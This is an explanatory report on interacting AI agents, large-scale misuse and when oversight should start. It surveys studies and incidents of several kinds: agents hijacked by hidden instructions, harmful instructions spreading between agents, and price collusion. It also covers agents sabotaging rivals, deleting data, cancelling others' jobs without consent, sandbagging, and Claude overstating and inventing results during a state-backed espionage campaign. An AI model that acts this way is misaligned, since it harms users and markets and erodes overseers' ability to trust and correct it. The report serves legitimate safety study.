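# Interacting AI systems, large-scale misuse and the timing of oversight

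## What are interacting AI systems, and what counts as large-scale misuse?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code environment. Two or more agents that affect one another form a multi-agent system. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and book travel, and as their suppliers and customers do the same, these agents increasingly interact. This raises two questions. Can people use many interacting agents to cause large-scale harm that is new, or that nobody would foresee by examining each agent alone? And when should AI developers and the governments that regulate them start checking for such harm, given that new models come out every few months?

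### Agents and how they affect one another

Most of these agents are built around a large language model, which has learned from a vast body of examples to produce text, including code and commands. An ordinary chatbot stops after it answers, whereas an agent runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent that plans how to make progress, acts through the tools it has, observes the outcome, and then plans again. Software around the model turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. Words like "plan" describe what the output looks like and don't imply human-like understanding or intent.

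According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI is that agents act directly on the systems they connect to. A wrong answer in a chat window has no effect until a person relies on it, but an agent's wrong action may take effect before anyone notices it.

Agents affect one another either directly, by communicating, or indirectly, by changing an environment they share. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) includes this distinction in its definition of a multi-agent system. Personal assistants interact directly when they exchange messages to find a meeting time for their owners. Trading agents can interact indirectly when one agent's purchases move a price and others respond to it, perhaps with no sign that another agent caused the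 change.

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights near a conference venue. The chatbot looks up the dates and the venue, then sends a plain-text request to a second agent, which makes the bookings. The request leaves out the departure airport and the class of ticket. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

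A third agent might set a hotel's prices and raise them when searches for rooms near the venue increase. It never exchanges messages with the booking agent, but each search by the booking agent can raise the price that agent later pays. If the booking agent responds to rising prices by searching more often, the two programs will together drive the price up. Someone who inspected either program alone might find nothing wrong with it.

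Indirect interaction between agents is easy to overlook. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found few that had deliberately connected their agents, except in coding, where one agent commonly hands sub-tasks to several others. But agents working for different people in the same firm could already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, so a company can have a multi-agent system without having decided to build one. The agents can all be separate copies run from one specification. A large group of agents that coordinates with little or no central direction is usually called a swarm.

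### Who controls the agents

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three settings, based on the least amount of common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction. The number of agents and how capable they are don't affect the classification.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. If the contractor's firm owns both the chatbot and the booking agent, it can inspect either agent, change its instructions or stop it, and read both sides of the exchange that went wrong.

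Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment on terms they negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform. Suppose the hotel sells rooms through a travel marketplace whose rules bind both the hotel's pricing agent and the firm's booking agent. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because a common framework covers both countries' regulators and air traffic control systems. The firm still controls its own agent, but it cannot look inside the hotel's agent, and its logs cover only its own systems. Once its agent has committed to a booking, the firm cannot reverse it alone. The two owners also want different things, since the hotel gains from a higher price.

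In an open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure, and there is no central authority to make every agent identify itself or to order all of them to shut down. The booking agent might deal with a website whose operator and purpose the firm cannot establish, and the firm may not know whether a person or another agent is on the other side. The firm controls only its own agent. It can restrict what the agent may do, or let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards.

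Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a setting through its own decisions about deployment, but a case they warn about suggests that other people's decisions can also play a part. A firm may assume that it governs the whole system when it designs a customer-service agent for human customers. If a customer then uses their own agent to make an enquiry, the system includes an agent that the firm does not control, and the firm may not notice.

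The three settings need some adapting to cover deliberate misuse, because the study leaves out failures in which a person breaks the agreed rules. A fraudster who runs fifty agents has singular governance over them, which is the most control the scheme allows. The people and companies those agents contact are in an open environment, so the defenders lose much more control than the attacker does.

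### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse depends on intention. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm on purpose. A clear example is a criminal who uses a model to generate scam messages.

In an accident, nobody wants the harm, and the system fails at its task. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian government's summary of the Reid study, includes an example from a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent sent another a message asking it to use a contact list that did not exist. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The remaining agents took the file as evidence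 that the list had once existed and had been corrupted. They put all their effort into recovering it, although humans repeatedly told them that there had never been a list.

Misalignment means that an AI system acts against what its developers or users want, without a malicious person directing it. For example, a model may perform below its real ability on a safety test in a way that avoids further scrutiny, which researchers call sandbagging. A more capable agent would probably have avoided the accident of inventing the contact list, but greater capability may make sandbagging harder to catch.

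Accidents and misalignment are often hard to tell apart. Reid and colleagues mention an agent that deleted the emails of a director of alignment at Meta, and a coding agent that deleted a company's live database. A record of such a deletion is not enough to show whether the agent misread an instruction or whether its training had left it inclined to complete a task regardless. Bengio and colleagues classify both unreliable performance and loss of human control as malfunctions.

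Misuse is hard to separate from both when an outsider hijacks someone else's agent. Casper and Mindermann list hijacking through hidden instructions among the problems that most need research. Suppose an attacker takes over the firm's booking agent and makes it spend money at a hotel that does not exist. To the firm this looks like a malfunction, because its own agent made absurd bookings with valid permissions. It is still misuse, because the attacker intended the harm, but the firm is a victim and the attacker may not appear in any of its logs.

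With more agents, there can be more steps between an attacker and the damage. An attacker might take over only a chatbot, which then sends a request that a booking agent processes as usual. Reid and colleagues point out that errors and attacks can spread between agents along the same pathways. Investigators may therefore have to contain the damage before they know whether there was an attacker.

### Large-scale harm and the meanings of "new"

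Harm is large-scale if it reaches many victims, causes a very large loss, or spreads too fast for people to respond. A scam that takes $50 from each of 200,000 people costs them $10 million in total, though many may never report it. An intrusion that shuts down one hospital has a single target but may do grave damage. A harmful instruction that passes from agent to agent may do little at each step and still count, because a failure among agents can cascade faster than a human can intervene, as Reid and colleagues warn.

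These measures are hard to convert into a legal threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act is concerned with general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm", a phrase that contains no number. Of the three measures, speed bears most directly on when oversight should begin, because a check that takes a week is of little use against a failure that is over in an hour.

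Claims that AI makes "new" harm possible can mean at least three different things:

- People can now cause a kind of harm that nobody could cause before.
- People can cause a familiar harm at a greater scale, for example by running ten thousand tailored scam conversations where a human team could manage ten.
- The harm is harder to foresee, because tests of each agent alone do not reveal it.

These claims are easy to confuse. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources writes that none of the failures in the Reid study are "entirely new", and later on the same page that multi-agent systems "pose an entirely new set of risks". Both statements can be true if "new" means something different in each. Human sellers have long raised prices in step without an explicit agreement, so pricing agents that do the same cause a familiar harm, but faster and on a larger scale. The stronger statement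 rests on the argument that nobody can identify multi-agent failures by examining individual agents, which is a claim about how well people can foresee the failures.

A better candidate for a new kind of failure is many copies of one agent making the same mistake together. Reid and colleagues say this has no analogue in a workforce of independently minded employees. Even agents built on different models may share blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. But whether the failure is new depends on comparing agents with employees. Ordinary software also fails in the same way on every machine that runs it, so compared with software, this looks like an old failure in a more capable kind of program.

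*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the report that set the agenda for this research, has a similar scope. It covers risks that emerge, become much harder to deal with, or differ in kind when agents interact.

The three claims need different evidence. For a familiar harm at greater scale, researchers need to estimate marginal risk, the harm that a technology adds beyond what people could already do with existing means. They can do this by comparing how well people perform a task with an AI model and with, say, only an internet search. That method works poorly for a harm that nobody has foreseen, because the researchers must know which task to set. Evidence of unforeseen harms has to come from putting agents together and observing what happens.

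### The development cycle and what oversight consists of

Bengio and colleagues divide the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which often overlap:

1. Data collection and curation, in which developers gather and clean the training material, much of it from the internet.
2. Pre-training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.
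3. Post-training, which refines the model for its intended uses, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Developers alternate this with tests until the results satisfy them.
4. System integration, which adds the other software that a usable product needs, such as a chat interface, content filters and tools.
5. Deployment and release, which put the system to use inside the company, outside it or both.
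6. Monitoring and updates after deployment, in which developers track how the system performs and change it, often with further training.

Deployment includes internal use and public release, which matter separately for oversight. In internal use, a developer runs a model inside the company before, or without, releasing it to the public. Casper and Mindermann report that AI developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. Agents may therefore be interacting, with real responsibilities, before anyone outside the company has seen the model.

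A developer can release a model by hosting it on servers it controls or by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Hosting lets the developer monitor how people use the model, alter it and cut off access. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and run it where the developer can't monitor its use. Casper and Mindermann describe the resulting spread of risk as irreversible and the safeguards on such open-weight models as relatively easy to remove.

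Oversight consists of evaluation, monitoring and the power to act on the results. Evaluation means testing what a system can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. Monitoring means watching a system in use for signs of harm. The power to act includes delaying a release, taking tools away from an agent, closing an account and withdrawing a model. Reid and colleagues use "oversight" more narrowly, to mean keeping agents' activity visible to people who can interpret it and intervene, and they treat evaluation as a separate practice. A model can still be evaluated after its weights are published, but the developer loses most of its power to act.

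A legal or voluntary duty of oversight also needs a trigger, the condition that makes it begin. The trigger might be the amount of computing used in training, a measured capability, a company's revenue, a planned release or an incident. The choice determines which stages the duty covers, so a duty that begins at public release misses internal use. A duty that begins at a set amount of training compute can start before anyone knows what the model can do, and one triggered by an incident starts after something has gone wrong.

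All of this describes one developer and one model, but a multi-agent system may combine models from several developers, who update them on their own schedules. If the hotel updates its pricing agent, the booking agent's surroundings change even though the contractor's firm has done nothing. Casper and Mindermann therefore advise organisations that deploy multi-agent systems to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even when each agent has passed its own evaluation. An organisation that owns all the agents can run this test alone. Under federated governance it needs the other owners to take part, and in an open environment it may not know who they are.

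## What can a group of AI systems do that one system cannot?

A group of agents can make many attempts at once, divide a job and share what each member finds. Because the agents communicate, errors, harmful instructions and misplaced trust can also spread from one to the next. Much of the experimental evidence comes from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a set of tests that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in August 2026. Few of the tests that researchers ran in 2026 included a person who intended harm, so most provide only indirect evidence about misuse.

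### Many attempts at once

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of completing some difficult task. If someone runs 50 copies and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

This result depends on the copies' attempts being independent. The 2% might instead mean that the agent can solve one problem in fifty and always fails at the other forty-nine. In that case, 50 copies working on the same problem will all succeed or all fail, and the chance of success stays near 2%. If the copies work on 50 different problems, the chance of at least one success is again about 64%. Shared failures are therefore less of an obstacle for a criminal who will accept any victim than for one who needs a particular victim.

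On some tasks, copies of one model come close to failing together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small open-weight model bet on the answers to two-option questions. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of about 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

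N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation. Ten copies are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies barely helps, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as N grows, which is also about 1.4. Accuracy did not improve between 5 and 40 copies. Pairs of different models had a lower correlation, 0.40, which would make ten different models equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

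This formula describes how much a group's combined forecast improves, so it does not directly give the chance of one success in 50 attempts. The questions also came from a test of common misconceptions, where models may be unusually likely to make the same errors. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt any estimate that treats 50 copies as 50 independent attackers.

Anthropic tested parallel work by having AI agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It gave 45 agents the same instructions, their own virtual machines and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran other agents independently and assigned each a section of code.

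With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws over 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 over 6.5 million. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and their number is a rough measure of the work done.) The rates were about ten and three flaws per million tokens, respectively, but coordination does not explain the whole difference. Roughly half of the flaws that the coordinating agents found were outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Within those directories, the two methods found comparable numbers of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so each method found some that the other missed.

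Attackers look for flaws too, so a malicious person could probably benefit from the same arrangement. The experiment does not show how much, because no agent had to use a flaw against a defended system. Software owners can run the same search and repair what it finds. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a swarm running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

### Specialisation and shared work

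The agents in the swarm could choose where to search. They built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will eventually outperform uncoordinated search, although its per-token comparison does not show this yet.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown flaws in real software substantially more often than single agents did. This is closer to misuse than only finding weaknesses, because the agents carried out attacks, but researchers directed them.

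Searching for flaws suits a group because one agent's failure does not spoil another's work. Building something with connected parts is harder. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a browser-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but most of these never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents merged a high proportion of their changes while also collaborating on the same files.

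All of the games were poor. It made little difference whether Anthropic let the agents form their own teams, prescribed the teams or put one agent in charge. If these results carry over to misuse, a swarm would be more useful for causing harms made up of many separate pieces, such as thousands of scam conversations, than for carrying out a plan whose parts depend on one another. But coordination differed so much between model generations that this limit may not last.

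### How instructions and behaviour spread

An instruction or a way of behaving can pass between agents much as an infection does. Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, a simple version is:

R = contacts per day × chance of passing on × days until cleaned

Suppose an affected agent contacts 20 others a day, passes the instruction on in 5% of contacts and stays affected for two days. Then R is 20 × 0.05 × 2 = 2. Each round of infections is twice as large as the last, so the tenth reaches about 1,000 agents. If operators clean each agent within half a day, R falls to 0.5, and one affected agent leads, on average, to only one further infection in total. In this example, the outbreak grows only if agents stay affected for more than one day. The formula assumes that every contact is with an unaffected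 agent, so it is more accurate early in an outbreak.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) states the same threshold differently. An idea with probability p of taking hold at each meeting tends to spread when an affected agent meets more than 1/p others. If p is 5%, the threshold is 20 agents, and the agent in the example meets 40 before anyone cleans it.

The researchers used an automated search to produce ideas that agents would pass on, then tested them in teams of six coding agents and in long chains of brief meetings. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash could adopt an ideology of AI supremacy from another agent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Ideas often became milder as they passed along a chain. A brief warning in an agent's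 instructions made it almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which appeared a month later, reports wider spread. The paper describes simulations of deliberate attacks on assistants that belonged to different people and could not message one another directly. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60–80% of the assistants even when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and it passed through chains of up to eight assistants. A chain ended when an assistant failed to keep the harmful instruction or pass it on.

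The researchers tuned their attack for each model, so these rates apply to a determined attacker. Along with *Mind Viruses*, this is some of the most direct evidence about misuse, because someone deliberately tried to make the instructions spread. But both results come from simulations in which nobody was looking for infected agents and cleaning them.

Harmful behaviour can also start by accident. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) distinguish between an agent that devises an unsafe strategy and one that adopts it from another agent. The group, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, was responding in part to reports that OpenAI agents had coordinated an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers tested four model configurations in 20 scenarios. Agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of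 cases where they inherited another agent's unsafe work. Rates for inherited work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers directly asked for the same harm.

An agent's record of refusing harmful requests may therefore be a poor guide to what it does with work that another agent hands over. This matters more as the number of tasks grows. A deviation that occurs once in 100,000 tasks will occur about ten times a day among agents that complete a million tasks a day, and each occurrence could start a chain. Wu and colleagues did not observe such a chain, however. They used a modified model to produce the unsafe work and then gave it to the agents, so the experiment measures how susceptible a recipient is but not how often a chain would start.

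### Misplaced trust

False information spreads more easily when agents accept what other agents tell them. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. The agent couldn't observe the situation itself and relied on reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

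Accuracy fell as the dishonest scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models dropped to 62%. One dishonest participant can thus damage an agent's decisions even when it also has three honest sources. The test is relevant to misuse because the false reports stand in for a deceiver, but they followed a simple script. A real deceiver might adapt to the agent's choices, and a real operator could warn the agent or verify the sources.

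More suspicion would not solve the problem, because groups also fail when their members give too little weight to what only one of them says. In another Anthropic test, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked that favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running on other models in only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so dividing the information made the groups less accurate.

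Both failures allow early errors to last. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, describes "information cascades", in which early judgements spread through a group whether or not they are correct. The study for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a similar problem in long plans, where early errors compound at every later step. In an extreme case, the group of agents trying to recover the imaginary contact list kept searching despite repeated human corrections.

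People have reputations, courts and peer review to help them decide whom to believe. Anthropic points out that AI agents have no equivalents yet. In its view, these institutions work mainly by changing the incentives to tell the truth rather than by making each listener a better judge.

### Collusion

Cooperation becomes harmful when agents should be competing. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers prefer the cheapest. Competition should push prices towards cost. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list.

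*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) casts doubt on whether AI agents collude in every market. In its experiments, two "patient" agents, which put a high value on future profits, raised prices by 22%. Three raised them by 36%, but four raised them by only 11% and five by only 3%. Collusion also broke down when agents based on language models faced sellers that used an older kind of learning algorithm, and prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 rounds.

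The two sets of results differ on how many sellers can collude, and Anthropic does not report how far prices rose in its game. The danger of collusion is probably greatest in markets where a few sellers use similar agents. Nobody in Anthropic's game told the agents to collude, so a company could profit from a cartel it never intended. A company that did intend one might be able to cite an innocent instruction in its defense. Neither experiment tested a seller who set out to rig a market.

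### Identical mistakes

Agents that run on the same model with similar instructions often make the same choice even when they have many options. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building test, 18 of 30 agents chose exactly the same name for a code branch. When Anthropic asked a swarm to create something impressive, over half of the agents built one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to one another and divided up the possibilities.

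Persistence becomes harmful when agents share a limited resource. In one test, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with a fixed capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Persistence might have worked for one agent alone, but when all of them tried it, the system became almost useless.

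This looks like a deliberate attempt to overload a service, but no one intended it. Attackers have long had other ways to overload services, so the test provides little evidence about the marginal risk from misuse. It is more informative about accidents, particularly if one popular agent is used in many places at once.

Using different models helps less than it might seem, because they can fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked coding agents from several developers to write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. 48 programs passed an initial check, and the researchers then tested these on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. The shared failures clustered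 in difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

People make shared mistakes too. Ron and colleagues were repeating a 1986 experiment in which programs written by 27 people also failed together more often than chance would predict. This weakens the argument that correlated failure is unique to AI, although human programmers do not share a single model as copies of an agent do. Redundancy still helped, as taking the majority vote of three of the agents' programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

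The same limit applies to defences that use one model to check another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that layered defences rely on their parts failing under different conditions. A company that buys its monitoring agent from a second provider may get less protection than it expects if both providers' models fail under the same conditions.

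An attacker who uses copies of one AI system wastes attempts when the copies fail together. But if the targets are copies, an attack that works on one may work on many, since agents built on similar models tend to share vulnerabilities. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this "monoculture collapse".

### Agents with incompatible goals

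Similar agents can also come into conflict. Anthropic ran three copies of the same model and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Because there was only one program, at most one agent could succeed. Anthropic observed the agents over four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

Agents on every model sabotaged one another, sometimes with malicious code that could copy itself. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had explained their conflicting instructions and asked for a human to step in. By contrast, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or were never resolved. Greater capability brought mixed results, since the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before reaching a truce.

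The instructions were ordinary, and none mentioned attacking anyone. The test therefore shows that a conflict between legitimate tasks can lead to harmful acts, which is closer to misalignment than to misuse. It does not measure how the same agents would respond if a person asked them to sabotage a competitor.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

A property "composes" if a group must have it whenever every member does. Being made of steel composes, but weighing less than a kilogram does not, because many light parts can make a heavy machine. Safety does not compose either, as Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

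Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a small example to prove that agents can reach a forbidden outcome together even if none of them can reach it alone. Suppose a forbidden outcome F becomes possible only when abilities A and B are both present. An agent with only A cannot reach F, and neither can an agent with only B, so each passes a test for F. When they work together, the group has both abilities and can reach F.

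A company might have one agent that can read customers' card numbers but cannot send anything outside the company, and another that can send email but cannot read the numbers. Neither agent can leak the numbers alone, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second.

The proof rules out a guarantee of safety, but it does not show how often real groups are unsafe. Spera acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and that security specialists have studied combined permissions for decades. In 900 recorded tasks from public test collections, 42.6% included a step that needed two or more things at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that such combinations are common, but not how many are dangerous. A program can quickly work out everything a group could do if it is given a list of every ability and every rule for combining them, but nobody has such a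 list for general-purpose agents.

Agents that are safe individually can also be unsafe together because their effects add up. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and each agent sends 30. Any agent will pass a test on its own, but four of them will overload the service. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that errors may be tolerable in isolation and still compound across a network.

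A malicious person can divide harmful work among AI systems so that no part looks harmful. Schroeder de Witt raises this concern about coordinated attacks. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adversaries combined individually safe models to complete misuse tasks that neither model completed reliably alone. Because the study assumed an adversary, it provides more direct evidence about misuse than tests of cooperative agents do.

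Researchers disagree about the extent to which better models would help. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* argues that how agents are connected determines whether a system is safe, and that larger models make the effects of those connections worse. Anthropic's results only partly fit this, since Mythos 5 resisted the lying scout better than the Sonnet models did and reached truces far more often than the two oldest models in the conflict test. Results from a direct comparison between single agents and teams are more mixed.

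### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. One agent on the team managed the project and divided it into eight parts. The other eight each programmed one part and had no direct contact with one another. The researchers ran each test about 30 times for each of five Claude models.

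In the first job, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to identify at least 95% of the patients who had it. The business goal was to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

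Teams gave up much more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis patients identified by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share identified by single agents' programs. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 points with Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. The second task was a program that recommended news articles, which involved a trade-off between views and misinformation. On this task, the gap between teams and single agents was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models. A good result on one task therefore did not predict a good result on the other, and the gap did not consistently shrink as models improved.

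The researchers' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points, so they statistically account for 84% of it. The explanation was weaker for the news program, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

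Neither reviews by other agents nor a group chat reliably helped. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a named safety lead who had the authority to change any part of the program. This supports the explanation, because the remedy makes one agent responsible for the whole program.

A third set of tasks comes closer to misuse than the two programming tests, in which no one wanted patients to die or readers to be misled. The agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help evading sanctions, lending on predatory terms or manipulating opinion about an election. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote proposals that scored worse on ethics than a single agent's. There were some gaps between teams and single agents with Opus 4.7, and smaller ones with the other models. This suggests that a client with harmful aims might sometimes get more help from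 a team than from one agent. But another AI model graded the proposals, nobody carried them out, and all the agents were versions of Claude.

### Agents that serve different people

Agents that work for one employer at least share a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead studied agents that worked for different people and had to share a limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. In each, they compared one coordinator that served everybody with a team of agents, one for each person. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba.

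Even when the agents could communicate, teams usually did worse. The table gives average results for two of the models.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
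| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

The causes varied. In the computing-budget setting, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 agents to 16. Agents on the OpenAI and Alibaba models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the group orders, the important request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed to the order before processing the message.

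Fixes aimed at specific failures improved results. The researchers reran group orders that had failed and blocked the agent from checking out until it had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the block. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, better than the coordinator. So separate agents don't necessarily do worse, but someone has to understand the particular failure and have enough control over the setting to correct it.

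None of the users in these scenarios had harmful aims, but their agents did damage by serving them badly or at others' expense. A malicious person running a whole swarm would avoid much of this trouble, because one coordinator could direct every agent. The operator of a shared calendar or computing budget usually cannot direct the agents that use it, because each one takes instructions from its own user.

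## What misuse and accidents have been recorded so far?

In the best-known case of deliberate misuse, one coordinator directed every agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. Since then, companies and governments have reported many more cases of misuse, as well as incidents in which agents broke into real systems without being asked.

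### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software split each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate Claude agents, collected the results and kept track of the attack, sometimes over several days. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by misleading it about the purpose of the work.

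Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and what data to take. In one example, agents worked on a break-in for 1–4 hours, and a person spent 2–10 minutes reviewing their findings and approving the next step. In another, agents spent 2–6 hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent 5–20 minutes on their part.

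This division of labour lets a few people attack many targets. If every four hours of agents' work needs ten minutes of a person's attention, one person could in principle supervise 24 attacks at once.

However, Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made up data. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything the agents reported, which used up some of the time saved by automation. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

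Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

Some security researchers outside Anthropic doubted its account, especially the estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work. The account is hard to check because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as server addresses, for other defenders to look for in their own records. Anthropic inferred the percentage from the number, speed and pattern of requests, but did not show the calculation. The figure also depends on what counts as work. The group relied mostly on common open-source security tools, many of which already automate tasks that would take a person days, so part of the AI's share may be work that ordinary software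 would have done. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, noted in the same month that Google researchers had found existing AI attack tools not very successful.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it recommends that defenders use AI. But if it had wanted to exaggerate the attack, it would have had little reason to publish its model's mistakes and the low number of successes. The doubts are mainly about how much the AI contributed. Anthropic was well placed to see that several agents had worked on parts of the same attack, because they all ran on its systems.

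### Groups of agents in later operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they do not show how common such misuse is. Five of the cyber operations involved several agents:

| Operation | Targets and results | How the agents worked |
|---|---|---|
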